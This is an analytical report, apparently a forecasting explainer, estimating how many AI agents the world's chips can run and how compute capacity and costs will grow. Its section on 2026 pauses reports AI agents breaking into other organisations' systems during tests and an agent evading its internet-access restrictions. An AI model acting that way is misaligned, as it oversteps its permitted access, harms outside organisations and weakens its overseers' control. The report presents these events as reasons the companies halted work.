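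The speed level behind the figure of 57.5 agents per chip is unknown. Wccftech doesn't give one for its figures, and Nvidia's accounts leave some doubt about it. Nvidia claims a lead of up to 20-fold per megawatt. Its blog post compares the chips at 20 and 60 tokens a second, but according to an AI-generated summary of its technical post, the 20-fold lead is at the third level, 180 tokens a second.

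The table applies all four methods to OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 and converts the answers to the same units. The last row gives one value for H200s and another for GB300s, counting a GB300 as 2.5 H100s because of its greater arithmetic speed.

| Method | What one agent or worker needs | Running at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-4, on Davidson's assumptions | 10 tokens a second at 10¹² operations each | 12 million | 49 million |
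| Brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 0.12 million | 0.49 million |
| Tokens, at human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day | 26 million | 111 million |
| Tokens, at METR task costs | 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day | 0.8 to 8 million | 3.3 to 33 million |
| Measured agents, running DeepSeek V4 Pro | A share of a chip, from AA-AgentPerf | 0.7 million (H200) to 11 million (GB300) | 2.8 to 46 million |

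The brain method is the outlier. The measured range overlaps heavily with the range from METR tasks, which is mildly reassuring, although a running session is not the same as a completed hour of work. The 16-fold spread in the last row also shows that "H100-equivalents" are a poor guide to how many agents chips can run, because the unit compares chips by arithmetic performance, and newer chips have improved much more at running agents than at arithmetic.

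### From memory chips to billions of agents

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, which Li and Bye summarise, extends the measured method to the whole world. It covers chip production from 2025 through 2027, including many chips that had not yet been made, and has three steps.

Li and Bye start with forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply. They then convert the memory into the number of GB300-equivalents that manufacturers could build with it. In the simplest version of this step, a GB300 carries 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips. Finally, they multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run. At AA-AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per chip, 3.5 million chips would run about 200 million DeepSeek agents.

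The number of agents a stock of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 170 million concurrent agents with the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model whose weights anyone can download, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion. At 57.5 agents per chip, that would take about 33 million GB300s. If Epoch AI assumed about that many chips, a GB300 would run only one to five agents on a top model.

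Multiplying the 30 to 170 million agents on top models by the same factor of 4.2 (168 ÷ 40) gives about 126 to 714 million full-time equivalents. Stewart gives 140 to 720 million, and Li and Bye give 140 to 700 million, so the differences look like rounding. The title of Li and Bye's article, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, fits the number of full-time equivalents, or of agents on cheaper models, better than the number of agents on top models, which is 170 million at most.

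The estimate is high even for an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip runs agents and none is used for training, research or chat. If agents got only a fifth of the chips, the share Li and Bye assume for paying customers, there would be 6 to 34 million agents on top models, or 28 to 144 million full-time equivalents. Delays in building data centres would push some of these agents past 2027. However, the estimate leaves out chips made before 2025, and better software could fit more agents on each chip.

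The hundredfold difference between 7 million workers in 2025 and as many as 720 million doesn't measure growth, because the first figure covers one company's existing chips and is based on tokens, while the second covers three years of the world's production and is based on hours. A fairer update to the older figure would use Epoch AI's later estimate that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million. With everything else unchanged, that would raise the figure from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

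### The choices that matter most

The choice of model affects the October estimate more than any other choice. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, so switching the same chips to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by 32 to 63. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how much work customers will trust to the cheaper model. Outsiders can't use AA-AgentPerf to settle the figure for Claude, because they can't load a closed model onto their own chips.

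Longer contexts reduce the number of sessions a chip can hold, because each session's context takes up memory for as long as the session stays on the chip. Suppose a chip has 100 gigabytes left after loading its part of the model, and a session with 27,000 tokens of context takes up 2 gigabytes. The chip can then hold 50 sessions. If the average context grows to 270,000 tokens and the memory per token stays the same, it can hold only five, even if much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

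Such lengths are realistic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) measures growth in capacity using Epoch AI's index of how well different chips run agents. The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That is nearly ten times the average input in AA-AgentPerf. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced a benchmark of the same name in August. It includes contexts of more than a million tokens and sessions in which agents start other agents.

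A GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200 in Epoch AI's index, but 41 times per chip in AA-AgentPerf. Context length and Nvidia's tuning of its newer system may each explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's index is also limited because it predicts what the hardware should achieve. When Epoch AI checked it by running Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

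A chip can run more agents if each one runs more slowly, even if its total output stays the same. A chip that generates 1,200 tokens a second can run 60 agents at 20 tokens a second each, or 20 agents at 60. In practice, running agents faster usually also lowers the chip's total output, because it handles fewer sessions in each batch. Even the slowest speed in AA-AgentPerf is more than twice the human thinking speed that Epoch AI used.

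Forecasts of the number of AI agents are hard to compare if they leave out how fast each agent runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Each copy would run at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. The same total output could come from 50 million copies running at the forecast's figure for human speed, 10 words a second, or from 79 million running at Epoch AI's figure, 380 words a minute.

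01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million digital employees. In writing code and documents, where fast text generation helps, they could match 68 to 680 million people. But agents using ordinary desktop software work at human speed or slower, because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people and have to wait for menus and windows to load.

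Epoch AI's utilisation range of 5% to 30% accounts for a factor of six in its 2025 estimate. Measuring agents per chip avoids that uncertainty, but using a 168-hour week to convert agents to full-time equivalents assumes that they always have work to do. If agents ran only while the people directing them were at work, each would supply 40 hours a week. The factor of 4.2 would no longer apply, and 30 to 170 million concurrent agents would be worth the same number of full-time equivalents.

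That still leaves the question of whether an hour of agent time does an hour's work. A rough correction is:

> hours of human work a week = concurrent agents × hours run × speed × success rate

Speed here means the time a person would need for a task divided by the time the agent takes. Suppose 1,000 agents run nonstop, work twice as fast as people and succeed at 46% of their tasks, the rate OpenAI reported in October 2026 for agents working alone on research tasks of two to four hours. They would do 1,000 × 168 × 2 × 0.46, or about 155,000 hours of work a week. That equals 3,900 full-time workers, close to the 4,200 estimated from running time alone, but only because the agents' extra speed nearly offsets their failures. At the same success rate, agents working at human speed on desktop software would equal 1,900 workers. If someone had to check every result for failures, the checking time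 would have to be subtracted too.

The formula also assumes that the agents work on separate jobs. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents to one hard problem often brings quickly diminishing gains, though they can still finish many problems sooner. For example, a thousand agents answering a thousand customers can do a thousand times the work of one, but a thousand agents working on the same mathematical proof probably can't.

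## Projecting growth in the capacity to run agents

To turn an estimate of how many agents today's chips can run into a forecast, each term needs a growth rate. If utilisation stays constant, the yearly growth factors combine like this:

> growth in agents = growth in chips × growth in performance per chip × growth in serving efficiency × growth in agents' share ÷ growth in capacity needed per agent

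Each factor is this year's value divided by last year's. Serving efficiency is the output that software gets from a given chip.

Google's TPU chips show how the first two factors combine. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter (2 ÷ 1.65).

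In AI 2027's forecast, the baseline rates of growth are 1.65-fold a year for the area of AI chips produced and 1.35-fold for performance per unit of area, which together raise computing power 2.2-fold a year. If, for example, better software also gets 1.5 times as much from each chip and agents' share of computing power rises from 40% to 52% that year, the capacity available to agents grows 4.3-fold. But if each agent then needs twice as much capacity, the number of agents grows only 2.2-fold.

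The capacity each agent needs can easily rise that much, because agents are working on longer tasks. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second all the chips sold by the end of 2025 from Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate was 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Going from 25,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts output twelvefold, which would cancel about two years of growth at the 3.4-fold annual rate that Epoch AI estimated.

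Software gains have limits too. Speculative decoding, the token-guessing shortcut that AA-AgentPerf allows, multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Most big providers probably use it already, so they can't expect to get that gain again. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real tests, chips reached about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum memory speed. Better software could therefore increase the memory speed reached to a little over three times its current level at most.

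### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. To compare this with other growth rates, it helps to convert them all to doubling times:

> doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| What grew | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months |
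| Total 8-bit computing power | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 8.7 months |
| Total capacity for agent inference | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 months |

The 8-bit measure counts operations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that operators often use for inference. The last row measures new sales, while the other three measure everything sold so far. This matters because a total can grow faster than sales only for a while. Suppose an operator with 100 chips buys 200 more, tripling its total. If its purchases then grow 2.5-fold a year, it buys 500 the next year and 1,250 the year after. Its total grows 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of its purchases.

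Growth in the world's total computing power also seems to be slowing. Epoch AI notes that sales growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, and the 3.3-fold average includes that surge. For a forecast that starts in late 2026, growth of about 2.5-fold a year in raw computing power is a better starting point than 3.3-fold.

### The Inference Performance Index

Capacity for agents grew faster than computing power because newer chips improved most at the work agents require. Epoch AI measures this with its Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each has 262,000 cached tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, the links between chips, and whether the chip can calculate with less precise numbers, which take up less memory.

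Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 show why memory and the links between chips matter. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a GB300 holds only 288. Several chips therefore have to share the model and exchange results for every token they generate, so slow links would delay them all.

The stored context takes up about 33 kilobytes per token, or 8.6 gigabytes for a session of 262,000 tokens. The chips have to read all of it each time they generate another token. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to store about 2,360 such sessions alongside the weights. But if the rack reads memory at 30% of its maximum speed of 576 terabytes a second, it could generate 35 tokens a second for only about 500 sessions, or seven per chip, before any gain from speculative decoding.

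A GB300 has about twice the memory of the older H200 and 1.7 times the memory speed. Faster links and less precise arithmetic probably explain much of the rest of the GB300's eightfold lead in the index. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's agent inference capacity but only 50% of its peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of the agent inference capacity.

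Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold. This range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not about how well software uses those chips. If software for newer chips is less mature, usable capacity may have grown more slowly than the index.

In May, Epoch AI had found growth of only about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long contexts. The two results probably differ because of caching. In the May model, chips process the whole input of every request from scratch, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the November index, the context is already cached, so most of the work is reading memory. Agents are closer to the November case, since Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the context in their benchmark comes from the cache. The 4.6-fold figure therefore suits long agent sessions better, while 3.4-fold may suit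 work that involves reading a lot of new text.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Capacity per chip rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, but the next chip, the VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. The slowdown is already visible in sales. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

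### Who has the chips and what they do with them

Five leading AI developers used an estimated half or less of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the running total. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

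OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their computing capacity can grow faster than the world total if they outbid other customers. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own use, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal increased Anthropic's capacity without adding to the world's supply of chips.

But this kind of growth can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than chip production. A forecast for one developer can therefore use a higher growth rate than a forecast for the world, but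 only for a few years.

OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving a larger share to research in 2024. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and less to the final training runs that produce new models. The split may differ at other developers, but none can give all its chips to customers' agents without falling behind in research.

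Research and inference also overlap, because researchers run models too. AI 2027 estimated that in 2025 the leading developer would use 30% of its computing power to serve customers, 20% to generate training data, 3% to automate research and 2% to monitor its models. All four uses involve inference, and together they total 55%. A forecaster counting only agents that earn money would need to use just the 30% that serves customers, minus the part used for chat.

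### Physical limits

High-bandwidth memory is one of the two tightest limits on chip production. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply in 2025, measured by value. They can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on producing more memory. Micron, which makes this memory, estimated that the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though part of that rise may reflect higher prices. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI.

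Memory is also getting faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, faster than their computing power. This helps explain why capacity for agents has grown so quickly, but the estimate includes some chips that have shipped and are not yet in use.

The other tight limit in 2025 was advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The same four companies used over 90% of the main type, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls CoWoS. Monthly CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Measured by the midpoint of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

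The processors themselves were easier to get. AI chips took only about 12% of the output of the most advanced production lines, which also serve phones and computers. If AI chip production grew 1.65-fold a year and those lines didn't expand, AI chips would take 89% of their output after four years (12% × 1.65⁴). AI 2027 projected that this limit would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

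Finished chips then have to be installed in data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing hardware took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it said this took only weeks. Epoch AI's range of 12 to 16 million running chips assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. If the building isn't ready, the chips also have to wait for construction.

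Electricity may become the tightest limit as chip production grows. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the world's AI power capacity to New York State's peak use of around 30 gigawatts. AI 2027 had forecast that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes.

Running 100 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 60 to 85 gigawatts if efficiency improves for two more years at OpenAI's 2025 rate. That year, OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled while its power capacity tripled, so each unit of computing needed about a quarter less power. The low estimate starts from 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on OpenAI's figures. The high estimate starts from 1.5 kilowatts, based on the world figures and assuming the 30 gigawatts covers all 20 million chips sold.

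Much of that demand would fall on the US grid, because 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. AI 2027 projected that AI would use 50 gigawatts in the US by the end of 2027, or less than 4% of national generating capacity. But it projected that national capacity would grow by only about 70 gigawatts from early 2025, so AI would take more than half of the increase.

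National totals are also a poor guide to whether a particular site can get power. A data centre that uses a gigawatt may need new transmission lines and transformers before the local grid can supply it, even if power plants elsewhere have capacity to spare. Operators can build their own generators, but those need equipment, fuel and permits. A forecast should therefore count only sites that have a date for their grid connection or their own power supply, and treat the rest as plans.

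### Pauses in 2026

Developers can also choose to leave capacity unused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies acted after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

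OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Agents depend on tools, so a complete halt to tool-using inference would stop every agent running on those models, though news coverage mostly treated the decision as a pause in training. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

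Some of this work has probably resumed. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on real tasks from its own work, so newer models from both companies were available to at least some outsiders. But OpenAI may still be restricting unreleased models, and Anthropic may not have restarted the outside tests.

These pauses affect forecasts of agents more than forecasts of hardware. The chips remain in place, and when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up most of the capacity Astra had used. A forecaster could model a pause as a temporary fall in the share of capacity given to the best agents, with a smaller fall in the total in use. A longer pause could also slow hardware growth if it cut the revenue that pays for new chips.

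### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, AI 2027 projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 projection was close, since chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year and 12 to 16 million were running.

The 2027 figure also looks reachable. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, which means sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will sell 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, bringing the total to about 137 million. If chips are installed one or two quarters after they are sold, about 85 to 108 million would be running at the end of 2027, assuming data centres and power supplies keep up.

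AI 2027 expected the leading developer to have 15 to 20 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's plans could bring it into that range. It forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. Josh You uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which is 6.3 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. With two years of efficiency gains at the recent rate, 12 gigawatts would support about 19 million H100-equivalents.

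AI 2027 forecast a million AI copies, each running at 50 times human speed. Besides estimating the number of chips, it assumed that the leading developer would have its own specialised inference chips, and that its best model would shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters in 2027 while becoming superintelligent. AI 2027 describes its hardware estimates as better informed than its later sections, which depend on very rapid progress in AI. The hardware estimates could therefore turn out right even if nobody can run a million such copies.

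The forecast's figures are also inconsistent. The million copies at 500 words a second come from the summary, but a detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, the total output implied by the summary is about 2.6 times that in the table.

In both versions the copies work on the company's own research, so neither is a forecast of agents for sale. AI 2027 projected that the company's average computing power would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 15 million in late 2027, while the share serving customers fell from 30% to 13%. Computing power for customers would therefore grow 6.5-fold, while the total would grow 15-fold. For comparison, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 were about 3% of a million, before accounting for any difference in speed.

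### Extending one year's growth to four

If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would increase 448-fold in four years. Small errors in the annual rate compound quickly, so Epoch AI's range of 4.2 to 5.1 for one year becomes 311 to 677 over four. This uncertainty is the smallest problem with the projection.

A better method projects the capacity added each year and then adds it to the total. If the world had one unit of agent capacity in mid-2025, it had 4.6 units in mid-2026, so chipmakers added 3.6 units that year. If yearly additions grow 3.3-fold annually, the rate at which quarterly additions had been growing, they would be 11.9 units in the next year, then 39, 129 and 427. The total would rise from 4.6 units to 612 in four years, a 133-fold increase.

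| Assumption after mid-2026 | Growth in capacity over four years |
|---|---|
| Total grows 4.6-fold every year | 448-fold |
| Additions grow 3.3-fold every year | 133-fold |
| Additions grow 2.5-fold every year | 51-fold |
| Total grows 2.6-fold every year | 46-fold |

The third row uses the recent growth in the computing power of chips sold, which assumes that new chips no longer improve faster at inference than at arithmetic. Actual capacity could fall between the second and third rows' projections if improvements such as the VR200 continue, or below the third row's projection if power or memory runs short. All four rows assume that every chip keeps working, although operators will retire some older ones.

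The spending required is another check on the projection. Josh You estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take chips from other users, even fourfold annual growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, four doublings would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15% of today's gross world product. The 4.6-fold rate would probably require even more spending, unless chips became cheaper much faster.

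None of these rows gives the number of agents. If capacity grew 51-fold but the average agent came to need 12 times as much of it, the same share of the chips could run only about four times as many agents. The 12-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of 25,000-token and 128,000-token requests.

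## Estimating how costs fall with cumulative production and scale

The number of agents a budget can pay for depends on what each one costs to run. If that cost falls by three-quarters, the same money runs four times as many. Forecasters often take the rate of the fall from an experience curve, or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who described it in aircraft manufacturing in 1936:

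> unit cost = c₀ × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate.

With a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.32. Ten doublings of cumulative production, a 1,024-fold increase, bring the cost down to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of where it started. If cumulative production grows 7% a year, that takes about a century. The total computing power of AI chips has been doubling every seven months, and at that pace ten doublings take under six years.

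### Fitting the curve

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

> ln(unit cost) = ln(c₀) − b × ln(Q)

Researchers plot cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, draw the best-fitting line and read b from its slope. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. If cumulative production rises from 100 to 1,600 units while the cost falls from $50 to $20, then b = ln(50 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(16) = 0.33, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%.

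Solar panels are the standard example of costs falling with production, with a learning rate near 20% over several decades. American nuclear reactors became more expensive as the industry built more of them. Our World in Data (2025) publishes cost histories for 66 technologies, including both of these, mostly from the Santa Fe Performance Curve Database. These show cost over time, so fitting an experience curve to them also requires production figures. For example, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, says that lithium-ion batteries became cheaper by a factor of 1.16 a year from 1991 to 2024. That implies a learning rate of 20% if cumulative production grew 1.6-fold a year, but only 10% if it grew 2.65-fold.

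The same calculation works for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Cumulative computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, so b = ln(1.49) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.33, which gives a learning rate of 21%. The match with solar panels is partly luck, because it depends on measuring production in computing power, so that a better chip raises both performance per dollar and the amount "produced". If the number of chips had doubled each year and we measured production in chips instead, the same 49% would give a learning rate of 33%.

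### Why steady growth hides the cause

A cost can also fall with time, whatever the industry produces, because of research or progress in other industries. If m is the yearly rate of that fall, then:

> ln(unit cost) = constant − b × ln(Q) − m × t

When cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, ln(Q) rises by g every year and the logarithm of cost falls by b × g + m. We can estimate this sum from the data, but not b and m separately, even with more years of steady growth. For AI chips, g is ln(3.3), or 1.19, and the yearly fall is ln(1.49), or 0.40. Attributing the whole fall to production (b = 0.33, m = 0), the whole fall to time (b = 0, m = 0.40), or half to each fits the data equally well.

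The two explanations give different forecasts when growth in cumulative production changes. If cumulative production grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, learning from production would raise performance per dollar by 36% a year, while progress over time would still raise it by 49%. After four years, a dollar would buy 3.4 times as much computing in the first case and 4.9 times as much in the second.

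Lower prices can also raise production, rather than the reverse, by attracting more buyers. Wartime arms production is a better test than most markets because governments order weapons for reasons other than price, and output jumps suddenly. AI has had no comparable test. Chip sales surged in 2023, but spending on AI research was rising at the same time and could also have lowered costs.

Production is still very unlikely to explain most of the fall in the price of AI itself. One estimate below is that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. For a 3.3-fold growth in cumulative production to explain all of that, the learning rate would have to be 77%, nearly four times the rate for solar panels.

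### Serving many agents at once

Scale can also make agents cheaper, most clearly through batching. Chips can read the model's weights from memory once for a whole batch of sessions, but must read each session's stored context separately.

Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and each session's context takes up 2. With one session, the system reads 102 gigabytes per token. With 50 sessions, it reads 200 gigabytes to produce 50 tokens, or 4 gigabytes per token, about 25 times less. Going from 50 sessions to 500 only reduces this to 2.2 gigabytes per token. Batching also helps less when contexts are long. If each context takes up 20 gigabytes, the system reads 120 gigabytes per token with one session and 22 with 50, about a fivefold reduction.

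Large linked racks can run bigger batches, but an operator that already fills its racks saves little per token by adding more. A company with a few idle chips of its own would save much more by moving its agents to a busy shared service. If an operator lost most of its customers, its batches would shrink and its unit costs would rise again, though it would keep whatever it had learned from past production.

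### Training once and running many copies

Training is a fixed cost that the developer spreads over every hour its agents work:

> cost per agent-hour = training cost ÷ total agent-hours + running cost per hour

If training costs $1 billion and running an agent costs $1 an hour, the full cost is $3 an hour over 500 million hours of use and $1.20 an hour over 5 billion. It can't go below $1 an hour, however many copies run. This is why Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the shift towards models that reason at length creates a lasting cost, because the developer pays for inference at every use. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the added cost may not last.

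The fixed cost is growing too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training cost per agent-hour falls by only an eighth a year if agent-hours grow fourfold a year, and rises by 40% a year if they grow 2.5-fold.

More expensive training can also make every copy more productive, which gives a stronger kind of increasing returns. Epoch AI starts from two assumptions. Doubling the computing power used to run a model doubles its output, and developers can trade training against inference: ten times as much training lets them cut inference by a factor of 10^c for the same output. Together these give:

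> output = constant × I × T^c

I and T are the amounts of computing power used for inference and training, respectively. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Its worked example begins with model A, which uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same number for inference.

| Model | Training, in 10²⁶ operations | Inference, in 10²⁶ operations | Output if c = 1 |
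|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much total computing power as model A and produces four times as much output, so each unit of output needs half the computation. If c were 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold and computation per unit would fall by 29%. In the simplest case, D runs twice as many agents and each produces twice as much, so a forecast of agent numbers should use the twofold rise in agents, not the fourfold rise in output.

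Developers make this trade by training a small model on far more data than would minimize the training cost of reaching the same performance, or by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Both techniques also lower the price of a fixed level of performance, so a forecaster who uses the price series below and then adds a bonus for increasing returns counts part of the gain twice.

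Training and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a limited span, often a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns don't require an unlimited span, as long as the trade still holds as training and inference grow in roughly fixed proportion. But every task needs a minimum amount of computation, so these returns must eventually run out. The example also assumes stable prices, which is hard to reconcile with the industry selling four times as much.

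### What research contributes

Research can cut costs without any increase in production. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and 20% for the mid-range Terra, and credited more efficient systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's account of using Sol, the largest of the three models, to find calculations that the serving software could do in advance or skip. Gains in shared software would probably have lowered the cost of Luna and Terra by similar percentages, so competition among cheap models may explain some of the difference between the two price cuts.

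Scale does affect research indirectly. A 1% saving is worth $10,000 a year to a company that spends $1 million a year on inference and $100 million a year to one that spends $10 billion, so the larger company can justify paying far more people to look for such savings.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much research contributes to falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the fall in the price of open models at a fixed benchmark score by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation.

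### What the price series show

Estimates based on the price per token show the fastest declines. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score and the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. But newer models often generate long reasoning before answering, so the price of an answer doesn't always fall when the price per token does.

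Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by pricing all the tokens a model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year among models that offered the best performance for their price. Across all models, it fell almost half as fast. The rate also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Their evidence for software engineering is thin, with 21 price points for 19 models.

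Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. The cost of running the best model can rise while the price of a fixed level of performance falls, so a buyer who always upgrades may pay more even though last year's quality has become much cheaper.

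*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, extends the method to newer models and five tests of maths, science and games. According to Pplware, the report takes the cheapest model that reaches each score and finds that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, after an adjustment for guessing. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.0004 a question for the same score. By comparison, the cost of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025. Epoch AI's figures for AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations, according to *The price of AI is crashing* in Tom's Hardware.

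The 13-fold figure is an average, and the decline slows as each capability ages. The cost of achieving a score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it, which would be 75-fold over a year, but two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a developer with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they don't test this. If they are right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from lower costs of running the model. They also warn that developers may train models for the tests, and that few customers switch to the cheapest model every time one appears.

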